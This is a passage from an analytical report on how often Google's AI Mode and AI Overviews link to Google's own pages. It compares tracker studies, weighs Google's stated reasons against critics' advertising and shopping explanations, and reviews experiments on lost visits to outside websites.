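Ahrefs probably does count this way. Storyboard18's *AI Mode's top 100 sources revealed* (September 2025) reported that Ahrefs had ranked AI Mode's sources using 5.5 million queries. BloggersPassion's *Top 100 Most Cited Domains in AI Mode* (2026) reproduces the counts, with google.com fifth at 568,774. Divided by the number of queries, that count can be compared with SE Ranking's study from the same summer.

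| Site | Ahrefs, citations per 100 queries | SE Ranking, links per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.6 | About 20 |
| YouTube | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| google.com | 10.3 | 71.6 |

SE Ranking and Ahrefs nearly agree on Wikipedia and YouTube, but SE Ranking reports seven times as many google.com links. However, between 9% and 11% of SE Ranking's answers contained a link to google.com, which is close to Ahrefs' figure of 10.3. A later ranking, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026), also describes the monthly change in a site's citations as a change in "the number of answers citing the domain".

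The two companies used different queries, so some of the agreement could be luck. Still, the figures show how google.com could supply 5.7% of links in one study and rank only fifth in another without either company making a mistake. A link count better measures how much of the clickable space goes to Google, while the percentage of answers that include a Google link better measures how often users see one.

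It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap in February 2026, because SE Ranking hasn't published the percentage of answers with a google.com link for that month. Similarweb may also ignore links to search results, but leaving those out of SE Ranking's data only reduces google.com's share to 8.0%, still almost three times Similarweb's figure.

### Profound's 8.4-fold rise

In July 2026, Profound reported that google.com's citation share in AI Mode rose 8.4-fold between April 15 and June 30, making it the second most-cited site. Almost all of the increase came from Business Profiles and Product Knowledge Panels. Profound counted more than 32 million links to Business Profiles and found the largest effect in hospitality and travel, home services, restaurants, real estate and healthcare. The product panels appeared most often when users compared products or asked about compatibility or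 specifications.

Profound's report doesn't give the share at either date, the number of queries or the country. Even so, simple arithmetic shows that its figures can't continue SE Ranking's series:

17.42% × 8.4 = 146%

Google.com ranked second on June 30, so the leading site had at least as many citations, and google.com had at most 50% of the total. Google.com's share had grown 8.4-fold since April 15, so its April 15 share was at most 6.0% (50 ÷ 8.4). The true figure was probably much lower, since no site is likely to have had half of all citations. If the leader had 15% on June 30, google.com would have started below 1.8%.

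Similarweb's data shows that the trackers already disagreed in February, so a later change by Google isn't needed to explain the difference. Google often tests link formats and could have removed many of its own links after February and then restored them, but Google.com's share would have had to fall by about two thirds in two months.

A better explanation is that Profound's software missed or combined links that SE Ranking counted separately. Suppose an answer names five plumbers, and each name is a button that opens a Business Profile. Software that looks only for ordinary web addresses may record no links. If Google then gives each button its own web address, the same software records five links to google.com, although the user sees little difference. Khromova's study shows that Business Profiles were not new in April 2026.

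The companies also label links differently. Profound treats addresses that begin with google.com/search? as Product Knowledge Panels, but ordinary Google results pages have addresses of that form too. Deda classified 59% of google.com links as search results, and Profound might have labelled some of the same links as product panels. Search Engine Journal concluded from Profound's data that the growth was mostly in cards and not in links to results pages, but that conclusion is only as reliable as Profound's labels. The difference in labelling can't explain the impossible 146%, because both kinds of link count towards google.com.

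In the news article *Google is AI Mode's No. 2 most-cited domain*, Goodwin wrote that citations to google.com had increased 8.4-fold, but Profound reported that google.com's share of citations had increased by that factor.

### Signs of a real change in spring 2026

Ahrefs saw a similar jump in AI Overviews at about the same time. Ahrefs' *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (June 2026)* (2026) placed google.com fourth, up 28 places in a month, with a share of 6.0%. The site in 32nd place in its rankings typically has a share of about 0.3%, so google.com's share may have grown twentyfold.

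Two companies are unlikely to have changed their software in the same weeks by coincidence, but Google was changing its links. On April 30, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Showing More Links & Citations Within AI Mode?* (2026) described answers with unusually many links, though its writer wasn't sure whether this was a test. A week later, the site's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) covered the changes Budaraju had announced.

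A test the following month could have raised google.com's share more directly. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards*, clicking a brand's name in some AI Mode answers opened a card, and the user had to click again to reach the brand's website. If a tracker records the card as a google.com page, it counts a link to Google instead of a link to the brand.

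These changes make it likely that something happened in Google's products, but they don't make it likely that users suddenly saw eight times as many Google links. If Google mainly gave existing cards new addresses, the trackers would record a much larger change than users saw.

Ahrefs' low ranking for google.com before June also suggests that Ahrefs had been leaving out links that SE Ranking counted. In 2025, SE Ranking found that more than 43% of American AI Overviews linked to Google. In March 2026, Deda described a post by the marketer Wil Reynolds about 17 AI Overview links, 15 of which opened another Google search. A tracker that counted such links would hardly have ranked google.com 32nd. It seems more likely that Ahrefs didn't count them than that Google had removed most of them by May.

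### Ahrefs' monthly rankings of AI Mode

By November 2026, google.com was first in Ahrefs' AI Mode ranking. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) gives it a mention share of 23.4% across a broad set of American queries. The site had climbed two places in a month, and its citations had increased by 53%. Dividing each site's November share by its growth since October gives google.com an October share of roughly 16%.

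This 23.4% can't be compared directly with SE Ranking's 17.42%. Mention share is a site's percentage of the citations that go to the 50 most-cited sites. Suppose a tracker records 1,000 citations, and 500 of them go to the top 50 sites, including 100 to google.com. Google.com's citation share is 10%, but its mention share is 20%.

Ahrefs doesn't publish the total needed to convert one into the other, but Similarweb's data gives an idea of the difference. Its top 20 sites received 42% of AI Mode citations. The twentieth had 0.67%, so the next 30 could have added at most 20 percentage points. The top 50 sites therefore received between 42% and 62%. If Ahrefs' citations were spread in the same way, google.com's share of all of them in November would have been between:

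23.4% × 0.42 = 9.8%

23.4% × 0.62 = 14.5%

Both are below 17.42%, but Ahrefs and SE Ranking also seem to count repeated links differently, so the lower figures don't mean google.com's share had fallen since February.

The increase since the summer is harder to establish. SEO-DAY's *Top 50 citation sources in Google AI Mode 2026* (2026) reported Ahrefs' July figures, with google.com fourth at 7.1%. SEO-DAY is a largely automated news site, and readers can't check the number on Ahrefs' own page because an AI agent replaces the figures every month.

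The July figures also closely resemble those in Ahrefs' AI Overviews ranking from the month before, so they may describe AI Overviews.

| Site | Ahrefs, AI Overviews, June 2026 | SEO-DAY, "AI Mode", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Reddit | 19.6% | 18.5% |
| Facebook | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| google.com | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Instagram | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Wikipedia | 4.8% | 4.8% |

SEO-DAY also says AI Mode has more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries, the same audience Ahrefs' June page gives for AI Overviews. However, SEO-DAY's opening sentence closely follows the one in Ahrefs' AI Mode article, and AI Mode and AI Overviews may have cited similar sites that month. Without Ahrefs' original July page, it is safer not to say that google.com's mention share in AI Mode tripled from 7.1% to 23.4%.

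The increase from October to November doesn't depend on SEO-DAY, but it has its own uncertainties. Google changed AI Mode's default model on 12 November, which may have affected the links. Google has also tested a new link format in ordinary search results. According to DesignRush's *SEO Roundup*, some results linked to google.com/goto?url= followed by the encoded address of the outside page. The user still reached that page, but a tracker that recorded only the domain would count a link to a newspaper as a link to google.com. DesignRush doesn't report such links in AI Mode, but they are worth checking for when tracking google.com's share.

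### Comparing google.com with YouTube

Dividing google.com's citations by YouTube's avoids the problem of different totals. This works whether a tracker reports mention share, citation share or raw counts, but it doesn't remove differences in how trackers treat repeated links.

| AI Mode data | google.com citations for each YouTube citation |
|---|---|
| SE Ranking, June 2025 | 4.1 |
| Ahrefs, summer 2025 | 0.6 |
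| Similarweb, January–February 2026 | 0.6 |
| Semrush, early 2026 | 0.5 |
| SE Ranking, February 2026 | About 5 to 7 |
| Ahrefs, November 2026 | 1.4 |

(The last figure assumes that YouTube was the site that fell from first to third in Ahrefs' November ranking, with 17.0%. The range for SE Ranking in February reflects the uncertainty about YouTube's share.)

The Semrush figures come from Artificial Studio (2026), which reported that Google ranked fifth with 11.8 million AI Mode citations and that YouTube had 25.9 million. PPC Land's account of the same research refers to monthly data from January to April 2026. The list uses the name "Google" rather than google.com, so the count may include other Google sites.

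SE Ranking is the outlier in both years. It recorded several times more google.com citations than YouTube citations, while every other tracker recorded fewer until at least early 2026. Clusters of Business Profile links could have caused the difference, but the search-results links can't have, because they appeared after June 2025, when the difference already existed.

Ahrefs' ratio more than doubled between summer 2025 and November 2026. Its data and SE Ranking's both show an increase for google.com, but the timing may differ. In early 2026, Similarweb and Semrush recorded ratios close to Ahrefs' from the previous summer, and Profound and Ahrefs recorded their large jumps later. A company that relied on one of these other trackers might have seen little sign in February of the increase that SE Ranking reported.

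### Academic research on AI Overviews and Gemini

All of these companies sell tracking software. Academic researchers have also measured how often AI Overviews and the Gemini model link to Google, but not how often AI Mode does. AI Mode can show different links, so their results are indirect evidence at best.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative academic study comparing AI answers with ordinary search. It used 14,212 queries, including real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and requests for local services. On 7 and 8 December 2025, the researchers ran 11,500 of them through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then compared the sources for the 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources.

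Grossman and colleagues calculated the percentage of queries for which each website appeared. Google.com and youtube.com both appeared in AI Overviews for significantly more queries than in ordinary results. YouTube also appeared more often in Gemini, but the difference was smaller. Most other large websites appeared less often in the AI tools than in ordinary search. AI Overviews had only slightly more sources than ordinary search, 9.24 against 8.75 on average, so the number of links doesn't explain why google.com and youtube.com appeared more often.

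The SE Ranking studies have no such baseline, so a high share for google.com in AI Mode could reflect how often Google's pages appear in search generally. Grossman and colleagues' result makes that explanation less likely for AI Overviews. But they compared AI Overviews with Google's ranked list of results, and an ordinary results page can also have maps, product listings and other Google boxes. Counting those would add links to Google in ordinary search and might shrink the gap between the two.

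Their checks also help address a common doubt about whether trackers' automated searches resemble real ones. For 100 queries, they compared an automated collection with searches done by hand in a signed-in browser. The sources in AI Overviews matched about as closely as they did between two automated collections. The device made more difference, with AI Overviews having 10.38 sources on average on phones and 9.42 on desktops. Two companies that simulate different devices could therefore get different counts from the same queries.

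The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show a rise. But its queries and processed data are public, unlike those of any commercial study of AI Mode, so other researchers could repeat the test.

### YouTube as a source

YouTube has been near the top of these rankings more consistently than google.com, especially in AI Overviews. Ahrefs ranked it first there in June 2026, with a 20.9% mention share, and in November, with 24.5%. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reported that YouTube also led in a Semrush study published that month. In AI Mode, YouTube came first in Semrush's data and third in Similarweb's, with a 4.91% share, well above google.com's.

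Zha and Chang (2026) found the same in health, where the quality of sources matters more than usual. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, they took the ten most popular searches on each of 12 topics, such as diabetes, depression and acupuncture, and ran them in 12 countries, using two languages in some of them. The 1,920 searches produced 11,944 citations. In the United States, Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other website, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization. YouTube also came first in many of the other countries.

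In China, where Google is unavailable, Zha and Chang used Baidu, the country's leading search engine. Baidu's own encyclopedia and other services ranked high, although an independent medical site, Bohe, came first. Zha and Chang conclude that Google and Baidu both steer users towards their own platforms.

That conclusion goes further than the data for Google. Zha and Chang did not collect the ordinary search results for the same queries, so they can't show how much more often YouTube appears in AI Overviews than in those results. The American ranking is also based on just 120 queries. Grossman and colleagues' comparison with ordinary search is stronger evidence of a tilt towards YouTube, though their queries covered many subjects besides health.

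A YouTube link also differs from most google.com links because other people and organisations make the videos. The channels that AI Overviews cited most often for English health queries included those of the American hospital systems Mass General Brigham, Temple Health and UC Davis Health. Mass General Brigham had 53 citations, and The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, had 20. Google earns advertising revenue from YouTube, but users who follow a link to a hospital's video still see the hospital's own work. Counting YouTube together with google.com fairly measures how often Google's AI answers lead to Google's platforms, but not how often Google made what people find there.

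### The measurements side by side

| Source | Answers studied | What the figure measures | Result | Compared with SE Ranking's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deda | AI Mode, June 2025 and February 2026 | Share of all links | google.com rose from 5.7% to 17.42% | The finding under test |
| Similarweb | AI Mode, January–February 2026 | Share of all recorded citations | google.com fifth, 2.85% | Much lower level; no trend |
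| Artificial Studio, citing Semrush | AI Mode, early 2026 | Number of citations | Google fifth, 11.8 million | Lower rank; no trend |
| Profound | AI Mode, April 15–June 30, 2026 | Growth in citation share | google.com up 8.4-fold, to second | Same direction; later and from a lower level |
| SEO-DAY, citing Ahrefs | Described as AI Mode, July 2026 | Share among the top 50 sites | google.com fourth, 7.1% | Uncertain; may be AI Overviews |
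| Ong | AI Mode, November 2026 | Share among the top 50 sites | google.com first, 23.4% | Same direction; level not comparable |
| Ahrefs | AI Overviews, June 2026 | Share among the top 50 sites | google.com fourth, 6.0%, up 28 places | Same direction, in a different feature |
| Search Engine Journal, citing SE Ranking | AI Overviews, 2025 | Share of answers | 43% linked to Google | Earlier history |
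| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews and Gemini, December 2025 | Share of queries for which a site appears | google.com and YouTube more common in AI Overviews than in ordinary search | Supports a tilt towards Google; no trend |
| Zha and Chang | AI Overviews on health, May 2026 | Ranking of cited sites | YouTube first in the United States | Concerns YouTube only; no trend |

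## Why does AI Mode link to Google, and what does Google say?

Google told the technology magazine WIRED in March 2026 that some links to its own search results are "shortcuts" to questions users are likely to ask next, and that they don't replace links to the web. Critics think Google wants to keep people on pages where it sells advertising. Two other explanations apply mainly to the cards. Google already holds the business and product details needed to answer many questions, and it is building a way to buy products without leaving AI Mode.

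More than one of these explanations can be true, and most of them cover only some of the links.

| Explanation | Links it could account for | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: users want to look up something mentioned in the answer | Search-results links | Users click the links often and type fewer follow-up searches |
| Data: Google holds the details users need | Business Profiles, product panels, Google Flights | Cards appear mostly where Google's details are better than those on other sites |
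| Advertising: more searches mean more ads | All of them, but especially search-results links | Google links more often to searches that show many ads |
| Shopping: Google wants purchases to happen on its own pages | Product Knowledge Panels | Panels become more common where Google offers checkout, but not elsewhere |

Only Google has the records for the first test. Outsiders could attempt the other three.

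### The Oscars example

WIRED examined an AI Mode answer about the Oscars. All 17 links in the text opened Google results, and three buttons led to other sites. If a tracker counted each button as one link, google.com's citation share for this answer would be 17 out of 20, or 85%. If the tracker ignored links to Google searches, the share would be zero.

A link on a film's title works more like a link inside a Wikipedia article, which opens another article about the person or film named, than like an ordinary citation. Readers who want evidence use the footnotes, and nobody would say that Wikipedia cites itself whenever one article links to another. SE Ranking's Mordy Oberstein wrote that 17% of citations were "to Google itself". That was accurate about where the links led, but it could give the impression that Google was the source of 17% of the information.

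Unlike a good Wikipedia article, the Oscars answer had no footnotes beside its claims. Every link in its text led to Google, so a reader looking for evidence had only the three buttons.

Suppose an answer says that a film won four awards, and the only link in the sentence is on the film's title. The link opens a page of Google search results, probably including a news report or an encyclopedia entry that lists the awards. The reader can check the number, but has to choose a result and find the passage, and the results don't show which page the model used. If the reader stops at an AI Overview above the results, they have only compared one of Google's AI answers with another.

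The page the model used may not be among the first results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of 55,393 queries, which found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the accompanying first page of results. A link on a film's title opens a different search from the user's original question, so it may be even less reliable for finding the source.

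A direct link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the sources. But a direct link at least gives the reader a particular page to compare with the claim.

### Links as shortcuts

Google had made a similar argument in April 2025, when it began linking from AI Overviews to its own search results. It told Search Engine Roundtable that people often typed a term from an Overview into a new search, and that a link saved them that step. Google compared the links to its older "People also search for" feature and said its tests showed people found them helpful. The statement included no figures from those tests.

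The explanation is plausible. Someone reading a list of Oscar winners may well want to look up one of the films, and a search offers reviews, cinema times and places to stream it. Microsoft's Bing introduced similar links at about the same time, but it also sells search advertising, so we can't tell from its decision whether the reason was convenience or revenue.

Google also said in its 2025 statement that its systems prioritise links to outside sites when they are highly confident that those sites will help the user. If so, a search-results link should be most useful when no single page is clearly the best choice. That part of the statement is harder to reconcile with the Oscars answer, because there are obvious pages to link to, such as the organisers' own list of winners or a film's official site.

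*How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google*, by the search-marketing firm Zyppy, describes an example of the same problem in AI Overviews. Zyppy asked Google whether Milwaukee, a maker of power tools, offers a lifetime warranty. The Overview had four links in its text, including ones on "Hand Tools" and "Warranty Process". None led to Milwaukee's official warranty page. They opened mostly irrelevant results, including a full page of battery ads. Zyppy chose the example to make a case against Google, so it can't show how common such links are, but it does show that a "shortcut" can take a user further from the answer.

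Google says the shortcuts don't replace web links. SE Ranking's data supports this if Google means the number of links, since links to other sites increased too. But a shortcut can still take a position in the text where an outside link could have gone. The Oscars answer had 17 such positions, and Google used all of them for links to its own search results.

Readers also need to tell the two kinds of link apart. In the AI Overviews of early 2025, underlined words opened a new Google search, while small icons opened a panel of outside sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews*. A user who didn't know this might reasonably have expected the underlined words to lead to a source. On its help page for AI Mode, Google promises ["helpful links to the web"](Google), which could create the same expectation.

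### Google's business and product data

The data explanation works best for local questions. If someone asks which nearby plumbers are open on Sunday, Google can take the hours from its Business Profiles, which list them in the same format for every company. Plumbers' own websites may omit the hours or make them hard to find. Search Engine Journal points out that businesses control much of this information through their profiles and, for retailers, the product data they send to Google.

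This explanation could account for the Business Profile links that dominated in June 2025, but not for the links to Google search results that made up most of the later rise. It better fits the growth in cards that Profound reported in spring 2026.

Differences between subjects give mixed support to the explanation that AI Mode links to whoever holds the most useful data. In Career and Jobs, it linked most often to Indeed, which has a large collection of job listings. But in Real Estate, google.com came first even though Zillow has a large collection of property listings. Profiles of local estate agents may account for some of the google.com links.

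Google also doesn't have to link to its own card just because it holds the data. AI Mode could take a restaurant's hours from its Google profile and link the restaurant's name to the restaurant's own website. Google must have another reason to open the card first, such as convenience for the user or a benefit to itself.

### Advertising and the critics' case

Danny Goodwin, Search Engine Land's editorial director, called the pattern in AI Mode "self-preferencing on steroids". He argues that the links keep people on Google's pages, where they see ads and other content that earns Google money. Deda makes the same argument and quotes several marketers who are worried about it. One of them, Azeem Ahmad of the agency Reflect Digital, says Google has become "its own primary source" and fears people will see a narrower range of views.

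In his objection, Ahmad treats every link to google.com as if Google had supplied the information. But most of the links in SE Ranking's February data opened search results, which list other organisations' pages. The objection about advertising is stronger, because it depends only on where the user goes after clicking.

Google has a financial interest in keeping users on its own pages. In the first quarter of 2026, its Search business brought in $60.4 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs*. Its Network business, which includes the ads it places on other companies' websites, brought in $6.97 billion. Google can earn money when a user leaves for a site that carries its ads, but its own search pages are a much larger source of revenue.

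In April 2025, Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, suggested that Google had not found a good way to make money from AI Overviews, so it sent people on to results pages with more ads and fewer Overviews. Schwartz added that the extra searches would help Google show investors that people were still using Search. Schwartz presented this as an opinion and said twice that it could be wrong.

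The first part of the argument is now weaker for AI Mode because Google is developing ads for AI Mode itself. In January 2026, *New tech and tools for retailers* (Srinivasan, 2026) said that Google was still testing these ads and announced a pilot called Direct Offers. For example, if a user asks for an easy-to-clean rug, a retailer can pay to show a discount beside the suggested products. Google therefore doesn't always need to send users to a results page to show them an ad. It may still earn more when they go there, but outsiders don't have the figures to check.

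SE Ranking's figures by subject also count against the simplest advertising explanation, that AI Mode adds links to Google wherever a click is worth most. Insurers and financial companies pay some of the highest prices for search ads, but google.com's share was low in both subjects and far higher in Entertainment and Hobbies. This evidence is weak because Google may take more care to link to established sources on financial questions, and because Travel, where google.com had its highest share, is also a major advertising market.

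Google says users find the links helpful, but that doesn't rule out a financial motive. A link can save someone from typing a search and also bring them to a page with ads. Even if Google published its tests and they showed satisfied users, critics could still be right about why Google chose this design over a direct link.

The two explanations can be tested against each other because some names are searched often but attract few ads, while other terms attract many ads but relatively few searches. Researchers could collect the linked words from several thousand AI Mode answers, along with similar words that had no link, and compare how often people search for each term and how many ads appear on its results page. If, among equally popular terms, those with more ads were linked more often, that would support the critics. If popularity predicted the links and ads made no difference, Google's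 explanation would be more convincing.

### Shopping inside AI Mode

Profound instead describes the product panels as "an early look" at the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a technical standard that lets AI systems exchange product, order and payment information with shops. Google developed the standard with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and launched it in January 2026.

In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, Google's chief executive gave the example of a shopper searching for a Monos suitcase. The shop can offer a new member's discount and suggest packing cubes, and the shopper pays through Google Pay without leaving the conversation. The shop remains the legal seller. With Google's older checkout button, the shopper completes the purchase on the shop's own website.

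The Keyword reported that the checkout first reached US shoppers with Etsy and Wayfair. In May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announced a shopping cart that works across retailers, expansion to Canada and Australia, and a later launch in the UK. Google also said people would soon be able to book hotels in AI Mode. Given these plans, it is reasonable to suspect that Google wants people who ask about products to buy them on its own pages.

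They don't show that the panels Profound counted were part of the new checkout. Search Engine Journal noted that Google hasn't confirmed the connection. A product panel is useful without a checkout because shoppers can use it to compare prices and sellers. Google also showed product information long before UCP existed.

Profound's interpretation would be fairly easy to test. According to Google's help page for retailers, the new "Buy" button appears only on listings that a retailer has marked with the data label "native_commerce". Researchers could count the buttons in a sample of product panels and compare countries with and without the checkout. If panels had become equally common in both groups, the checkout would be an unlikely cause. Even if the tests supported Profound's interpretation, it would explain only the product panels, since a link on a film's title or a plumber's name has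 nothing to do with the checkout.

### How Google changed its links in 2026

The changes Budaraju announced in May addressed several of the complaints about AI answers. Google put more links beside the relevant text and began to label links to publications that a user subscribes to. On desktop, hovering over a link in the text now shows the website's name or the page's title. Budaraju explained that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. These previews could also help users tell links to sources from links to Google searches, if they appear on both.

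The new suggestions for further reading weaken the case for linking to search results as a shortcut. For instance, an answer about green spaces in cities might suggest a case study of a restored stream in Seoul. Google can evidently anticipate what a user may want next and link directly to an outside page.

Google didn't say how many more links users would see in the text or announce an end to search-results links. Later data comes mostly from AI Overviews and is mixed. In September, *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* (Schwartz, 2026) reported data from the tracking company Peec AI showing that the percentage of Overviews with external links had risen from almost zero to more than 25%. The starting figure can't include every kind of link, because other studies had found several outside sources in a typical Overview. Peec AI may have counted only links within the text. Schwartz,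 who has a small investment in Peec AI, said the result didn't "feel" right.

Two months later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* that the first link in the text was appearing later. It was in the first third of the answer about 50% of the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. Both findings could be true if Google added outside links and placed them lower down, though neither finding covers AI Mode.

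In November, Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, said that people "want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). She distinguished between a page that only gives the time in Japan, which an AI answer can replace, and a fashion blog that people read for its writer's opinions. This gives Google a reason to keep linking to original work, but it doesn't explain why a particular phrase should open a Google search. Reid also described ending an answer with a question, such as what a trip is for and who is coming, which would help users continue without a link.

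Google has also begun to give website owners more information. It first offered a group of British sites figures on how often their pages appeared in AI answers (Google, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*). On 1 December 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Search Console now shows clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Site owners can therefore see how many people reach them from AI Mode, but not how many clicked a search-results link instead, because Search Console doesn't record those clicks.

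## Do links back to Google cost other websites visits?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI Mode's links to Google affect visits to other websites. Two experiments from 2026 found that people visit outside sites less often when they search in AI Mode, but neither tested whether the links to Google are the reason.

Coverage of SE Ranking's report tends to merge three claims:

1. AI Mode links to Google more often than it used to.
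2. People who search in AI Mode visit fewer other websites.
3. The links to Google cause the loss of visits.

SE Ranking counted links, not clicks, so its data support only the first claim. Other good evidence supports the second. A simpler explanation than the third is that people get what they need from the answer and don't click any links.

### Two experiments with AI Mode

In the first experiment, published in August 2026, Wang, Gleason and three colleagues randomly assigned 1,100 people to different versions of Google Search and followed their everyday browsing. It reached the trade press on 21 September, when Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, asked whether Google was lying about AI search. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) sets out the results.

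Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that one group used only AI Mode for a week. The proportion of their searches that led to an outside website fell by 18.8 percentage points. If 50 of every 100 searches had led to an outside website before, about 31 would in AI Mode. The researchers removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for another group, and the proportion rose by 8.8 points.

People in the AI Mode group clicked less on news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. They also trusted the results less, and their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. The sites may therefore have regained some of the lost visits through Bing or DuckDuckGo.

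For the second experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop and had them install a browser extension that could change Google's pages as they loaded. One group saw Google as usual, a second saw it without AI Overviews, and the extension sent the third to AI Mode for every search. The data run from 7 January to 10 February 2026, ending two days before SE Ranking collected its second set of answers.

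People in the AI Mode group clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, almost a third less often than people who saw Google as usual (0.52).

| | Wang and colleagues | Agarwal and Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,100 | 1,065 |
| Searches with an outside click, after removing AI features | Up 8.8 points | Up 10 points |
| Searches with an outside click, in AI Mode only | Down 18.8 points | Down 10 points |

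(Agarwal and Sen removed only AI Overviews, while Wang and colleagues removed AI Mode as well.)

The two experiments had similar results for the effect of removing AI features, but their results for AI Mode were less similar. One reason may be that Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as a single search, so a conversation with five questions and one click counted as one search with a click.

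Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode result as exploratory because many people dropped out of that group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others bypassed it by forcing Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed may differ from those who left in their clicking habits as well as their opinion of AI Mode.

In both experiments, participants also had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they already had a website in mind. Normally, people can use AI Mode just for the questions it suits. If those are mostly questions that would never have led to a visit, these figures overstate how many visits other websites lose.

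### The task matters

Semrush reported in 2025 that 92 to 94% of AI Mode sessions led to no visits to outside sites. In Agarwal and Sen's data, 70% of AI Mode searches led to no outside click, but the two samples differ too much to show a change over time. Semrush's figure is from AI Mode's first year, and Google has since changed both the model and the links.

Smaller usability studies suggest that much of the variation depends on what users are trying to do. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* describes tests in which people choosing doctors, dentists and other services still visited websites in most cases. It argues that earlier studies had concentrated on requests for information. Growth Memo, a search-marketing newsletter, likewise found that people in AI Mode clicked mostly when making transactions.

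Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026) reports fewer clicks when people were making a shortlist. It found that 64% of participants clicked nothing and that 74% of the AI Mode shortlists came straight from the answer. Participants who left AI Mode mainly wanted to check a candidate they had already accepted, whereas people using ordinary search clicked to discover and compare options.

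These differences make it harder to link SE Ranking's data to lost visits. Google's cards often appear for local services, and people choosing one are among the most likely to visit a website. A card could replace such a visit, but the Search Engine Land result shows that many visits still happen.

### Does the answer or the link keep people on Google?

The best available clue is Agarwal and Sen's test of AI Overviews. People made 0.38 clicks on outside sites per search when an Overview appeared and 0.61 when the extension hid it. If links to Google had caused that difference, people who saw the Overview should have made many more clicks within Google.

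They made only slightly more. Clicks within Google, a category that includes suggested searches and refinements of the query, averaged 0.12 per search with the Overview and 0.10 without it. Suppose every one of those extra internal clicks replaced a visit to an outside site. They would still account for only a small part of the loss:

0.02 ÷ 0.24 = 8%

The published difference of 0.24 in outside clicks was calculated before rounding. The difference in internal clicks is small enough that it could be due to chance, and Agarwal and Sen warn that they measured it less precisely. Even so, its small size suggests that the summary itself replaced most of the visits.

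The number of searches is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A link to a new Google search should add to a person's total, but people who saw Overviews made only about five more searches in two weeks than people who didn't, compared with an average of 98. The margin of error ranges from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

This evidence comes from AI Overviews, and AI Mode could work differently. AI Mode has no ordinary results below the answer, so a link to a Google search may attract people who would otherwise have scrolled down. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode didn't increase the number of searches per session, so their study gives no sign that many people follow such links.

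Position also seems to matter. Hiding an Overview at the top of the page raised outside clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Agarwal and Sen point out that they didn't choose the positions at random, so the questions may also have differed. But if position explains the difference, a Google link in the first sentence of an AI Mode answer could reduce visits to other websites more than several links in the side panel.

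### What click rates and traffic figures add

Much of the longer-running evidence also concerns AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that for searches with an Overview, the click rate on unpaid results fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Its next study, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), covered 53 brands and 5.47 million queries from January 2025 to February 2026.

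Click rates on searches with Overviews rose 85% in the first two months of 2026, according to Seer Interactive's *Search Engine Land and Other Search Pubs Cite Seer's 2026 CTR AIO* (2026). But an 85% rise after a deep fall doesn't restore the old level. If a click rate of 1% falls by 61% and then rises by 85%, it ends at about 0.72%.

Seer Interactive labelled each query by whether it had an Overview in the latest snapshot and applied that label to every earlier month. A query that gained its Overview in late 2025 therefore counts as an Overview query in January 2025. The label is more likely to be right for recent months, so the recovery is easier to trust than the comparison with early 2025. Still, two months is a short period, and 53 brands don't represent the web.

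Semrush's data also showed an improvement. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reports that for search terms with Overviews, the share of searches ending without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may have got used to the format and started to click more, or Google may have begun showing Overviews for a different mix of searches.

Browsing records from a panel give lower click rates. Pew Research Center analyzed almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also uses a month of browsing by 900 Americans, found that people clicked a source cited in the AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. So people seldom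 click even the citations that lead directly to outside sites.

Google said Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches was skewed. The objection is partly reasonable, because Overviews appear more often on questions that a short answer can settle, and people might click less on those anyway. Agarwal and Sen used random assignment, which removes that problem, so their result is stronger evidence.

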